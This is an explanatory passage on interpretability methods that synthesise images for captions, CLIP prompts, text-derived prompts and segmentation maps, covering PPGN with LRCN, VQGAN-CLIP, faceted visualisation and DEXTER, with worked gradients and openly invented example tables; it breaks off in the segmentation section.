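The PPGN sampler doesn't require $y$ to be a class. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with LRCN, a captioning network from *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014). LRCN joins an image network to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. At each position, the LSTM receives the previous word and a description of the image, and assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary. For PPGN, the image description was AlexNet's softmax output, a list of class probabilities.

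Write the caption $y$ as words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the last of which is a marker for the end of the sentence, and write $\phi(x)$ for the image description. The probability of the caption is the product of the word probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \log P\big( w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, \phi(x) \big).$$

Each word's probability depends on the image and on the words before it. If a caption begins "a red car" and the current image gives these words probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, their logarithms are −0.2, −2.3 and −0.7. Raising the probability of "red" to 0.4 would add 1.4 to the sum of the logarithms, whereas raising that of "a" to 1 would add only 0.2. No logarithm can exceed zero, so a single word can't dominate the sum by growing without limit, as a unit can in a plain sum of activations.

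Donahue and colleagues trained LRCN by maximising this same sum for captions that people had written, adjusting the network's weights. PPGN keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's code. In both cases the network receives the correct earlier words instead of its own choices, so an image can score well for a caption that the network would not write itself. Suppose an image gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 after the opening "a", and "bird" only 0.3. The bird caption can still score well if its remaining words are easy to predict, but when LRCN captions the image by always choosing the most likely next word, it starts with "a dog". To check whether an image produces the intended sentence, one has to let the captioner choose its own words.

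The gradient reaches the code in four stages:

1. **From the word to its score.** For a target word with probability $P$, the gradient on its raw score is $1 - P$. A word at 0.1 sends back a signal of 0.9, and a word at 0.98 sends back only 0.02.
2. **Through the LSTM to the image description.** The LSTM's memory follows the rule $c_k = f_k\, c_{k-1} + i_k\, g_k$, where $g_k$ is new content, and the "gates" $i_k$ and $f_k$, numbers between 0 and 1, set how much new content to add and how much old memory to keep. Going back one position through the memory multiplies the gradient by $f_k$. If this is 0.9, about a third of the signal survives ten positions, and if it is 0.5, about a thousandth does. But LRCN receives the image description again at every position, so each word also has a short route to the image.
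3. **Through AlexNet.** The summed signal says which class probabilities should rise or fall. It then has to pass back through AlexNet's softmax, where the vanishing factor returns, so an unlikely class passes back almost none of the signal that would raise it.
4. **Through the generator to the code.** Backpropagation continues from AlexNet to the pixels and from the pixels to $h$, as with a class unit.

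The result replaces the class gradient in the update for $h$, and the prior and noise terms stay the same. The method needs no further training because the generator, AlexNet and LRCN are already trained.

### Which captions worked?

Nguyen and colleagues report reasonable images in many cases. Captions for a red car and a blue car gave cars of the right colours, and "oranges" gave different pictures from "a pile of oranges". The car captions are the more useful pair because they differ in a single word, which must have changed the image, so the search was using more of the sentence than the word "car". The generator also drew "tarmac", "silhouette" and "woman" reasonably well, though none of these is an ImageNet category.

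The images were worse than those for class labels. "People" and "giraffe" were among the failures, and some results were fooling images that gave the caption a high score. The evidence is limited to a handful of captions, each with three or four images generated from random starting codes. Inception accuracy and the other scores apply only to class labels, and Nguyen and colleagues measured nothing similar for captions. They could have asked people to describe the images, or used a second captioning network to check them, as Inception does for class labels.

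They suggest three possible causes for the failures. The first is that a caption contains 10 to 15 words, whose gradients may conflict. Suppose two words have gradients of $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$ on two entries of the code. The search follows the sum, $(1, 2)$. A small step in this direction improves the first word in proportion to $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$ and the second in proportion to $-2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 0$, although a change to the second entry alone would have helped both. One could easily check for such conflicts by computing each word's gradient separately or by comparing long captions with short ones for the same scene.

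The second suggestion is that LRCN is easily fooled, so a better model of how image features turn into language might improve the results. Donahue and colleagues' figures partly support this. When they used a stronger image network than AlexNet, 33.7% of the captions that LRCN wrote for new photographs were exact copies of training captions. A network that so often reuses a training caption may need only a few cues in the image to choose one. They also found that LRCN never wrote some common words, such as "lady" and "guy", but often wrote "woman" and "man". A caption containing "guy" would therefore probably score lower than one containing "man" for any image, and the search might distort the picture to compensate for the wording.

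The third is that AlexNet and LRCN together form a very deep network, which weakens the gradient on its way back. The LSTM's depth is probably not the main problem, since every word has a short route to the image. AlexNet's softmax seems a more likely bottleneck. It would also help explain why giraffes are hard, a possibility that Nguyen and colleagues do not consider. They point out that giraffes and people are not categories in the generator's training set. The captioner has a similar limitation, because it receives the image only as probabilities for ImageNet's categories. Since "giraffe" is not one of them, LRCN has to infer a giraffe from the probabilities of other things. The success with "woman" and "tarmac" shows that a missing category doesn't always prevent a good image.

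A real photograph of a giraffe could help to separate these explanations. Run it through the encoder and the generator, and score the giraffe caption on the reconstruction:

- If the reconstruction shows a giraffe and scores higher than anything the search found, the generator can draw giraffes and the search failed to find one.
- If the reconstruction no longer shows a giraffe, the generator is at least part of the problem.
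- If an unrecognisable image from the search scores higher than the original photograph, the captioner is at fault, because its preferred image for the caption isn't a giraffe.

### The bird on the branch

The most informative failure is in the 2019 survey, where Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM, not PPGN, to search for images that LRCN would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees, but no birds.

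They then tested LRCN on a photograph of a bird from MS COCO, the collection of captioned everyday photographs on which it was trained. LRCN captioned the photograph correctly, but when they removed the bird with Photoshop, the new caption still mentioned a bird. They concluded that LRCN had learned a strong correlation between birds and branches, and that this bias might lie in either the language part or the image part of the network.

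An inability to draw birds is unlikely to explain the synthetic images, because the same method produced recognisable bramblings for the "brambling" unit. The edited photograph is stronger evidence because it involves no generator. It also provides the removal test that the paired images lacked, and the researchers used the synthetic images to decide what to remove. But it is only one photograph, and the editing might have left traces in the shape of a bird. The survey doesn't report how often LRCN would make this mistake, which could be measured by removing birds from a hundred photographs and, as a control, patches of similar size from a hundred others.

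The table uses invented probabilities to show why a search could settle for an image of an empty branch. It groups the words "is sitting on a" and leaves out the end marker. The last row gives the probabilities from the preceding words, without an image.

| Image | "a" | "bird" | "is sitting on a" | "branch" | Product | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a branch | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.130 | −2.0 |
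| Empty branch | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.108 | −2.2 |
| Bird on a lawn | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.011 | −4.5 |
| No image | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | −6.4 |

This captioner has learned that branches usually come with birds, so the empty branch raises the probability of "bird" from 0.02 to 0.5. Drawing the bird then adds only about 0.2 to the score. If the bird hides part of the branch and reduces the probability of "branch" from 0.9 to 0.7, that lowers the score by about 0.25, more than the bird added. The search would then leave the bird out, even though a better arrangement with both would score highest. A bird on a lawn scores far lower than a branch without a bird.

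Language habits can have a similar effect later in a sentence. One of LRCN's captions for a real photograph was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard". After the first nine words, "surfboard" might have a probability of 0.97 whatever the picture shows. Drawing the board could then add at most 0.03 to the score, which would barely steer the search towards drawing it. In Donahue and colleagues' preferred version of LRCN, the lower of two LSTM layers never receives the image, so part of the network specialises in this kind of prediction from text.

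Other researchers have studied the same error, called object hallucination, in captions for ordinary photographs. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) gives examples of captioners adding surfboards, frisbees and kites that were not in the picture, and attributes this to a strong language prior. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports the hypothesis that the main cause is the regular appearance of certain kinds of object together in images. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) shows that a recent small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, still makes this error. When the model described 5,000 photographs, its words for absent objects depended much less on the image, on average, than its words for objects that were present. The paper attributes this difference to language habits.

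*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) offers a way to tell the two causes apart by comparing, for each wrong word, the predictions of a model that receives only the image with those of a language model. In its example, a caption wrongly ended in "fork". The language model also ranked "fork" first, ahead of "spoon" and "bowl", while the image model's predictions fitted the word less well, so the error looks like a language habit.

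The word "bird" seems to need a different explanation. If the caption for the edited photograph began with "A bird", as the target sentence does, then only "a" came before the wrong word, and "a" could introduce almost anything. Something in the picture must have made "bird" likely, most plausibly the branch. This could have happened inside AlexNet, which may give bird classes some probability whenever it detects a branch, or in LRCN's step from class probabilities to words. AlexNet's output for the edited photograph would show which. If the bird classes still have high probabilities, AlexNet is responsible, but if they are near zero, LRCN is producing "bird" from the probabilities of other classes.

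### Would subtracting the image-free score help?

If some words are easy to predict without looking, it seems natural to subtract the caption's log-probability without the image and maximise

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y).$$

The second term could come from a separate language model or from averaging the caption's probability over many photographs. In the table's example, subtracting −6.4 from each score gives 4.4 for the bird on a branch, 4.2 for the empty branch and 1.9 for the bird on a lawn. The order doesn't change, and the first two scores are still 0.2 apart. The second term doesn't depend on the image, so its gradient is zero and the search takes the same steps as it would without it. Subtracting word by word doesn't help either, because the target sentence also fixes the earlier words. The term $p(y = y_c)$ dropped out of the PPGN sampler because it didn't depend on the image either.

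The difference is still useful for diagnosis. For the empty branch, the image raises the probability of "bird" from 0.02 to 0.5, a gain of about 3.2 in log-probability, compared with only 0.6 for "branch". This would show that the word "bird" comes from the picture rather than the sentence. For "surfboard", the probability is 0.97 without the image and 0.98 with it, a difference of about 0.01 in log-probability, which suggests that the network is predicting the word from the preceding words. The difference could also help in comparing captions for the same image, because $\log p(y)$ then varies, and subtracting it removes the advantage of stock sentences.

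One could also use the image-free probabilities to give predictable words less weight. That would help the search concentrate on "bird" rather than "is sitting on a", but "surfboard" would lose even the small weight it has. Rewriting the sentence might work better. In "a surfboard under a man on a wave", "surfboard" comes before the words that make it predictable, so its probability has to come from the picture.

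The subtracted term changes the search only if it depends on the image, as the log-probability of a rival caption such as "a tree branch covered in leaves" does. Suppose this log-probability is −6.0 for the bird on a branch and −3.5 for the empty branch. Subtracting these from the scores in the table gives 4.0 and 1.3, so the image with the bird now leads by 2.7 instead of 0.2. This has the same weakness as the impala–hartebeest contrast, because the search can also raise the score by making the rival caption less probable. And if LRCN gives each caption the same probability with and without a bird, no combination of the two will put a bird in the picture.

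Adding a bird classifier as a second condition would avoid that problem, and PPGN allows several condition networks at once. But the bird would then come from the classifier, and the picture would not show that LRCN associates branches with birds.

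## What changes when text enters through an image-text model or a diffusion model?

A captioning network scores a sentence one word at a time, which is part of the reason the search for a bird on a branch could leave out the bird. Since 2021 researchers have mostly connected text and images in two other ways. An image-text model scores how well a whole sentence fits a picture, and a text-to-image diffusion model draws a picture from a written prompt. Both give better-looking images than the captioner did, but the images are also easier to misread, because text can play three different roles in the search:

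| Role of the text | What the search adjusts | Question about the target network |
|---|---|---|
| An output the network must produce, or a sentence it must match | The image | What does the network accept as fitting this sentence? |
| A limit on what the image may show | The image | Among pictures of faces, for example, which ones activate this unit most? |
| The variable being searched | The words | Which words lead to images that activate this unit? |

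Suppose the final image shows a bird. If the search maximised the network's score for "a bird", the image shows what the network matches to that phrase. If a researcher put "a bird" in the prompt and then maximised a hidden unit, the bird is there because of the prompt, and only its details could be evidence about the unit. If the search chose the word "bird" while maximising the unit, the word is evidence about the unit, though the choice also depends on which words were available and how the generator renders them.

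### CLIP as the condition

The usual image-text model is CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector of the same length. Training raises the similarity between the vectors of a picture and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between mismatched pairs. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, write the score for a text $T$ and an image $I$ as

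$$s(T, I) = \frac{f_{\text{text}}(T) \cdot f_{\text{image}}(I)}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(T) \rVert \, \lVert f_{\text{image}}(I) \rVert},$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. To make an image for a sentence, the search looks for a latent code $h$ that maximises $s(T, G(h))$. The text encoder needs to run only once, because the sentence stays the same throughout. What remains is a direction search like those for groups of units, except that a sentence chooses the direction.

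Using CLIP avoids two problems that LRCN had. CLIP learned from pictures and text on the internet, and its image vector isn't a list of probabilities for ImageNet's categories, which don't include giraffes. CLIP also scores the sentence as a whole, so a word such as "surfboard" can't lose influence just because the earlier words make it predictable.

But a search guided by CLIP could still leave the bird off the branch. If the vector for an empty branch lies almost as close to the sentence's vector as the vector for a branch with a bird, adding the bird would barely improve the match. CLIP does learn associations of this kind. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a unit in its image encoder that responds to morning and, more weakly, to pictures of breakfast.

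### The CLIP-guided generators of 2021 and 2022

The release of CLIP set off a series of experiments in which programmers used it to steer existing image generators. The best-known result is VQGAN-CLIP, which was public from April 2021 and which Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe in *VQGAN-CLIP*. It is close to DGN-AM with CLIP in place of the classifier:

1. A generator called VQGAN turns the current code into an image.
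2. The program makes many altered copies of the image by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring it and adding noise.
3. CLIP compares each copy with the sentence, and the program averages the results.
4. The gradient passes back through CLIP and the generator to the code. A small penalty keeps the code's entries near zero.

After 400 rounds, the image usually resembles the description. The paper's prompts are much more elaborate than PPGN's red cars and oranges. For "sketch of a 3D printer by Leonardo da Vinci", the picture has visible pen strokes and paper. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well images matched 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, compared with 2.7 for minDALL-E and 3.3 for the better of two versions of GLIDE, both models trained to generate images from text. The other models had an advantage, because the team showed the best of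 five images from each but generated only one with VQGAN-CLIP. However, the team also chose the prompts and could test only smaller versions of the leading models. The ratings compare VQGAN-CLIP with text-to-image models, so they don't measure how much CLIP improved on a captioner.

The averaging in step 3 matters because a plain CLIP score can easily rise without the image matching the text any better. Liu and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph very slightly and got a much higher score for a text, although the picture looked the same. They also started a generator from a code that produced a dog and searched for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the image still showed a dog, with only a slight change in colour.

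Averaging the score over randomly altered copies of the image soon led the search to turn the dog into a white cat. To raise the average, a misleading pattern has to work on most of the copies, whether they are shifted, resized or recoloured, which is much harder than working on one exact grid of pixels. The score of the unaltered image also rose by a similar amount, whereas raising that score alone had not raised the average. An image that scores well only when it is left unaltered is probably a fooling image.

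Averaging should help much less against writing, because CLIP recognises written words and a word stays legible after small shifts and changes of colour. Goh and colleagues printed "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, and the answer from a classifier built on CLIP changed from "Chihuahua" (17.5%) to "pizza" (83.7%). In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, overlaying the word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" in 95% of cases, while covering less than 8% of the pixels. The success rate was 62% for "shark" and 46% for "meow", which was meant to give "Siamese cat". A search that maximises the CLIP score for "a pizza" could therefore succeed partly by writing the word, which would reveal something true about CLIP but produce a poor picture of a pizza.

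The generator, BigGAN, also limited the images Liu and colleagues could make. For "An elephant on top of a roof", it produced an elephant without a trunk and an unrecognisable roof. They got a better picture by pasting a small elephant image onto a background image and optimising the two together, so that the combined picture matched the sentence and the two parts blended well. Images for two class units could have the same problem, since a strange hybrid may only mean that the generator can't produce both objects in one scene.

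### Searching for a word's own vector

Diffusion models trained on captioned pictures have since replaced these systems for making images. Text is still a useful target for studying networks. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) make images directly from models such as CLIP, without a generator. Their method builds the picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions and adjusts them all at once. Random shifts and added noise at each step discourage fooling patterns.

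In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) apply the method to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images, to test whether a word and a picture of the same thing produce similar activations, and how early in the model. To get a vector for "Jupiter", they give the model the word, record the activations of one layer at that word, and subtract the average for 100 other words. They then search for an image whose activations in that layer point in the same direction. If an independent model, GPT-5, recognises the result as Jupiter, the word's vector must contain some information about how Jupiter looks.

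They tried over 100 concepts in seven of the model's 34 layers. GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals in images made from layer 1, although earlier work had found that text and images align only in the middle or late layers. It also recognised about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. The test was lenient because the question named the category, as in "What season is in the image if you had to guess?", and a random guess among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals.

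A recognisable Jupiter is good evidence that the word and the picture share something in that layer, but, as Wybitul and colleagues point out, an unrecognisable one may only mean that the search failed. Failed searches may also explain the drop in recognition that they report for the middle layers. They also give more weight to patches near the centre of the image, to encourage a single object, so the composition is weak evidence about Gemma.

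### Steering one unit towards faces or writing

Text can also limit what a unit's preferred image shows. This is most useful for units with many facets. CLIP's image encoder has extreme examples, such as a unit that responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". An ordinary search for such a unit's preferred image tends to show only one facet or an incoherent mix of several.

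Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the search towards a theme. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a post on the same work, lists text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature as themes. A collection of pictures defines each theme, so "text" means pictures of writing, not a prompt. For faces, the team used two collections of portraits.

The method splits the network at an earlier layer. Write $g(x)$ for that layer's activations and $f$ for the rest of the network up to the chosen unit, so that $f(g(x))$ is the unit's activation. A small linear classifier learns to separate pictures of the theme from ordinary photographs using $g(x)$, which gives each entry $g_i$ a weight $w_i$. The search then maximises

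$$f(g(x)) + \sum_i w_i \, g_i(x) \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i}.$$

Goh and colleagues got far better images with the derivative than by adding the simpler term $\sum_i w_i g_i(x)$, which omits it. They believe the derivative filters out theme features unrelated to the unit.

One can see this by treating the derivatives as constant during a single small step. Entry $g_i$ then gets a weight of $\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i} + w_i$ in the simpler objective and $(1 + w_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i}$ in the faceted one. CLIP has a "happiness" unit that responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". With invented numbers, a search for its face facet might look like this:

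| Entry detects | Effect on the unit | Face weight $w_i$ | Simpler objective | Faceted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smile | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A pair of eyes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The word "joy" | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The simpler objective rewards a pair of eyes even though they don't affect the unit's activation, so it would tend to produce a generic face. The faceted objective rewards the smile but not the eyes. The images for CLIP's emotion units fit this, since the face facets show smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock, depending on the unit.

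A theme can still mislead, because for any unit, a search for buildings will find whichever building activates it most, even if that activation is tiny. Each facet should therefore appear with its activation, preferably compared with the activations for ordinary photographs of the same theme.

High activations can also give a one-sided view of what a unit responds to. Goh and colleagues labelled over 400 images by hand for a unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", without knowing how much each image activated it. The highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations are far more common and mostly came from pictures of people of African descent, a response that a search for the maximum activation would probably miss.

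The researchers did learn something new from one image of this kind. An early picture for a unit that responds to South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which turned out to be the title of a South African television drama. Since none of them knew this, they couldn't have put the word there through their choice of prompt.

### Searching for the words instead

Optimising text instead of an image gives a result that people can read. CLIP allows this directly because its text and image encoders feed into the same score. Goh and colleagues fixed one unit of the image encoder and changed a piece of text step by step to find the text that best corresponds to it. For the happiness unit they got phrases such as "love a smile like this", followed by gibberish. For a unit that responds to crying they got "broken tepes, crier pic". These are the best of 28 cases, and they resemble early preferred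 images, with recognisable fragments in a jumble.

An ordinary classifier has no text encoder, so *DEXTER* (2025) puts a diffusion model between the words and the unit. Everything except one small vector stays frozen:

1. The method starts with a sentence that has blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___".
2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, receives the sentence with a learnable vector of 768 numbers in front of it. Changing this vector changes which words BERT prefers.
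3. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a score for each blank. The method picks one word per blank in a way that still lets a gradient pass through the choice.
4. A lookup table translates the words into the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, because the two vocabularies only partly overlap. BERT's words that have no counterpart become zeros, so the search learns to avoid them.
5. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence, in four denoising steps to save time.
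6. The target classifier processes the image. The loss, which the method tries to make as small as possible, is the sum over the selected units of the negative activation (for hidden units) or the negative log-probability (for class units).
7. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT to the learnable vector, and the cycle starts again.

The gradient is very small by the end of this long chain, so the method also stores the best word found so far for each blank. To test how much this contributes, the team generated 100 images from each final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. For prompts with several blanks, storing the best words raised the average from 12 to 75. So the method seems to work largely by trying words and keeping the good ones, and the gradient through the diffusion model may play only a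 minor part.

In one search for the class "patio", the words changed from "head" and "book" to "tree", "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". The search succeeded, but we learn little about the classifier from it, since we already knew the name of the class.

The words are more informative when they don't name the object. The Waterbirds dataset combines pictures of birds with backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. For a classifier trained on it, *DEXTER* found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. The dataset's makers built in this bias, so we know the words point to a real weakness in the training data. *DEXTER* found them without using any of the photographs.

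The team then used the words to sort the training photographs into typical and atypical groups, and retrained the classifier to do well on both. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few blond people are men, it was 91.3%, compared with 47.7%. Several rival methods came close to these figures or, on Waterbirds, exceeded them, but they needed the data to find the groups.

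### How good are DEXTER's explanations?

The main comparison uses 30 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. For each class, an earlier project had labelled the five most important units in the layer before the output. In 15 of the classes all five respond to the object itself ("core" features), and in the other 15 all five respond to something incidental ("spurious" features). For "dog sled", none of the five responds to a sled. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that the classifier assigned to the intended class:

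| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description from ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| *DEXTER* | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

For the core classes, ten minutes of optimisation gains 1.5 images over writing "a picture of a tiger", which is negligible given how much the classes vary. The advantage comes from the spurious classes, where it is about 20 images. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on the surroundings needs more than the object, and the class name doesn't mention the surroundings.

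*DEXTER* can also write a report on a class. A vision-language model captions 50 images that the classifier assigned to the class, and a language model searches the captions for common features. To check the reports, the team took visual cues from each one, added them to the class name and generated new images. The average score rose from 64.7 to 81.1. Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three, most sharply for "rifle" (from 85 to 68). The team concluded that the cues reflect what the classifier uses.

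That may be right, but the generator could also explain some of the gains. The prompt "A picture of a puck" produced no images that were classified as a puck, while adding "ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations" produced 79. Perhaps the classifier only recognises a puck when the image also shows a hockey game. Or perhaps Stable Diffusion didn't draw a hockey puck until the prompt mentioned ice hockey, as "puck" is also the name of a sprite. Testing the classifier on photographs of a puck on its own would settle this.

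The score for "space bar" rose from 6 to 57 when the words "grid layouts with framed artworks and black-and-white imagery" were added to the prompt, even though they don't describe a keyboard. The classifier may be treating any regular grid as a row of keys. One could test this by leaving "space bar" out of the prompt and checking whether the classifier still classifies grids of pictures as space bars.

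The human evaluations are weaker evidence. In them, 100 online participants compared generated images with photographs in which a heatmap marked the region that activates a unit. Participants more often saw similar meaning or context in *DEXTER*'s images, and similar colour, shape or texture in DiffExplainer's. Neither is obviously better, since a unit may well respond to a texture. *DEXTER* also scored highest on an automatic quality measure, with 0.94 compared with 0.89 for DiffExplainer and 0.74 for DGN-AM. This measure is based on whether CLIP places an image closer to "Good photo" than to "Bad photo", so it mainly reflects the realism of Stable Diffusion and provides very little information about the classifier.

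In another test, the team trained classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, both on balanced data and on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. Participants rated how well the resulting reports described the bias at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they already knew which bias each classifier had. The report on the younger group in the biased classifier mentions the excess of men only as a "slight focus", after possible biases in skin tone and facial features that the team had not introduced. Those could have come from the classifier, from the faces that Stable Diffusion tends to generate, or from the language model that wrote the report.

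### Did the prompt or the unit put the object there?

A diffusion model draws what its prompt mentions, whether or not that content helps activate the target unit. If the prompt is "a dog on a beach" and the image strongly activates a unit, both the dog and the beach will be in the picture even if the unit responds only to sand. The picture looks convincing because it is realistic and matches the prompt, but neither quality depends on what the unit responds to.

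The most direct check is to generate images with and without the unit objective, starting from the same noise, and to do this for both a neutral prompt and a specific one. Here is an example with invented activations:

| Prompt | Without the unit objective | With the unit objective |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo" | 1 | 14 |
| "a photo of a dog" | 9 | 15 |

Telling whether the unit responds to dogs in particular requires comparing the last image, which reaches an activation of 15, with the other three. The dog prompt alone reaches 9, so ordinary pictures of dogs do activate the unit. But the neutral prompt reaches 14 with the unit objective, and if that image shows a fluffy carpet, the unit can activate strongly without a dog. In that case, the dog in the last image comes from the prompt, and the differences between the two dog images are more informative, because they raised the activation from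 9 to 15. If the dog's coat became longer and curlier, the unit probably responds to fur.

*DEXTER*'s comparison with the class name is a partial version of this check. It shows that the optimised words add something for the spurious classes and almost nothing for the core ones. However, the score only counts which class came first. For tigers, lions and seven other classes, the class name alone already scores 100 out of 100, so the optimised words can't raise the score even if they double the unit's activation. Reporting the activations would fix that. Testing prompts with the same number of random but drawable words would also help, because a longer prompt may change the score just by adding detail to the scene.

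The team tested whether a bad start misleads the search by giving it a wrong first word, such as "lion" for "tiger". The average score was about the same as before (76.8 compared with 75.4), which suggests that the search over words doesn't depend much on a correct start. The test doesn't show what Stable Diffusion adds to every picture, because the same model draws the images in both cases.

The problem is harder for hidden units, because they have no class name to use as a baseline. A reasonable substitute would be to take the words found for one unit and measure how strongly the images generated from them activate a hundred other units. If the images for "dog" and "beach" activate most of those units about as strongly as the chosen one, the words describe images that the whole layer responds to and aren't specific to that unit.

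A method can also keep text out of the search, as BrainDiVE does with its empty prompt. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) makes its images without a generator, so no prompt can insert an object. It identifies the units that contributed to a classifier's prediction, runs a MACO search on the sum of their activations, and uses the resulting image to produce a written explanation. But the objective is still a plain sum, so the explanation could describe one easily activated unit instead of the group.

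## How can an image be made to match a segmentation map?

A segmentation map is a grid the size of the image in which each cell holds a category, such as sky or building. It specifies the category of every pixel, whereas a caption or prompt can name a building, some grass and a sky but gives little control over where each one goes. Segmentation networks normally produce these maps from photographs by estimating each pixel's category. A researcher can instead choose the map first, replace the classifier or captioner in the search with a segmentation network, and look for an image that the network would segment that way.

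### A score for every pixel

Write $m_i$ for the category that the map requires at pixel $i$, and $s_{i,c}(x)$ for the probability that the network gives to category $c$ at that pixel of image $x$. The objective adds up the log-probabilities of the required categories:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log s_{i,m_i}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. If the network's answers at different pixels count as independent once the image is known, this is the log-probability of the whole map. It plays the same role as the sum over words in a caption, and again no term can rise above zero.

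A sky pixel with a probability of 0.99 for "sky" adds a log-probability of −0.01 to the sum. Raising that probability further gains almost nothing, so the search works on the pixels that are still wrong. With raw logits, a large area of sky that is easy to produce could dominate the sum, as one unit can when two are maximised together.

The gradient reaches the latent code in three stages:

1. **At each pixel of the map.** Suppose a pixel should be "building", but the network gives "building" 0.2 and "grass" 0.7. The signal is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ on the logit for "building" and −0.7 on the logit for "grass".
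2. **Through the segmentation network to the image.** The network's answer at one pixel depends on the area around it, so each image pixel receives signals from many map pixels. Near the edge of the building, those signals can conflict.
3. **Through the generator to the code.** With $x = G(h)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \log s_{i,m_i}}{\partial x} \, \frac{\partial x}{\partial h}.$$

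This gradient replaces that of the class unit in DGN-AM or PPGN, and the rest of the update is unchanged. At CaffeNet's image size the map has 51,529 labels, but the search can adjust only the 4,096 numbers of the code. A match may still be possible because most maps consist of a few large regions, but moving one stretch of outline also affects other parts of the picture.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to match the spatial features of a convolutional layer. Write $F_u(x)$ for the layer's activation vector at patch $u$ and $F_u^*$ for the one we want there. The search then minimises

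$$\sum_u \lVert F_u(G(h)) - F_u^* \rVert^2.$$

This is the complete-vector matching described earlier, applied patch by patch, so it controls position as well as content. It also constrains the image much more than a segmentation map does. Suppose a patch of green grass has activations of $(8, 2)$, dry grass has $(3, 7)$ and sky has $(0, 1)$. If the target is green grass, dry grass is at a distance of 7.1 and sky is at 8.1, so dry grass is nearly as wrong as sky. Either kind of grass would satisfy a segmentation map. A map is also easier to make, since anyone can draw one by hand, whereas target activations usually have to come from a photograph.

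### A building on grass under a blue sky

The original example of the map search comes from the team that built ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 photographs in which a single annotator outlined and named everything visible. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes the collection and the segmentation networks the team trained on its 150 most common categories. In the example, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce in their survey, the team extended DGN-AM to match a map with a building on green grass under a blue sky.

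The team describes the method in one short paragraph of an earlier conference version. They adjusted the generator's code to make the image strongly activate the segmentation network's output at each pixel. They give no formula, so it isn't clear whether they maximised logits or log-probabilities, or whether they weighted some categories more than others. They show two synthetic images for each map next to the original photograph, but don't report how well the images match. The longer account of ADE20K leaves out scene synthesis and lists only two applications: grouping categories into broader ones, such as furniture, and removing objects from photographs.

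This shows that the search can arrange a few large regions, but the test is easy because the arrangement is the usual one. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues took the most frequent category at each position across ADE20K and got sky at the top, then wall, building and floor. This fixed map is correct for 20.9% of the pixels in an average photograph. A generator trained on photographs will probably put the sky at the top without guidance, so the fair comparison is with images made for the same three categories without specifying positions. A more unusual map, with the building squeezed against the left edge, would be a better test.

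### Why small objects disappear

Every pixel has equal weight in the summed loss, so large regions contribute most. In an invented map that is 50% sky, 48% grass and 2% person, the person covers about 1,000 pixels at CaffeNet's image size, roughly a 32-by-32 square. If the search starts with all 150 categories equally likely at every pixel, each pixel has the same loss and the person accounts for 2% of the total.

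Now compare two images. One is a clean, empty field. The other includes a person, but drawing the person has made the grass and sky slightly less convincing. The table gives the probability of the required category in each region, followed by two ways of averaging the log-probabilities:

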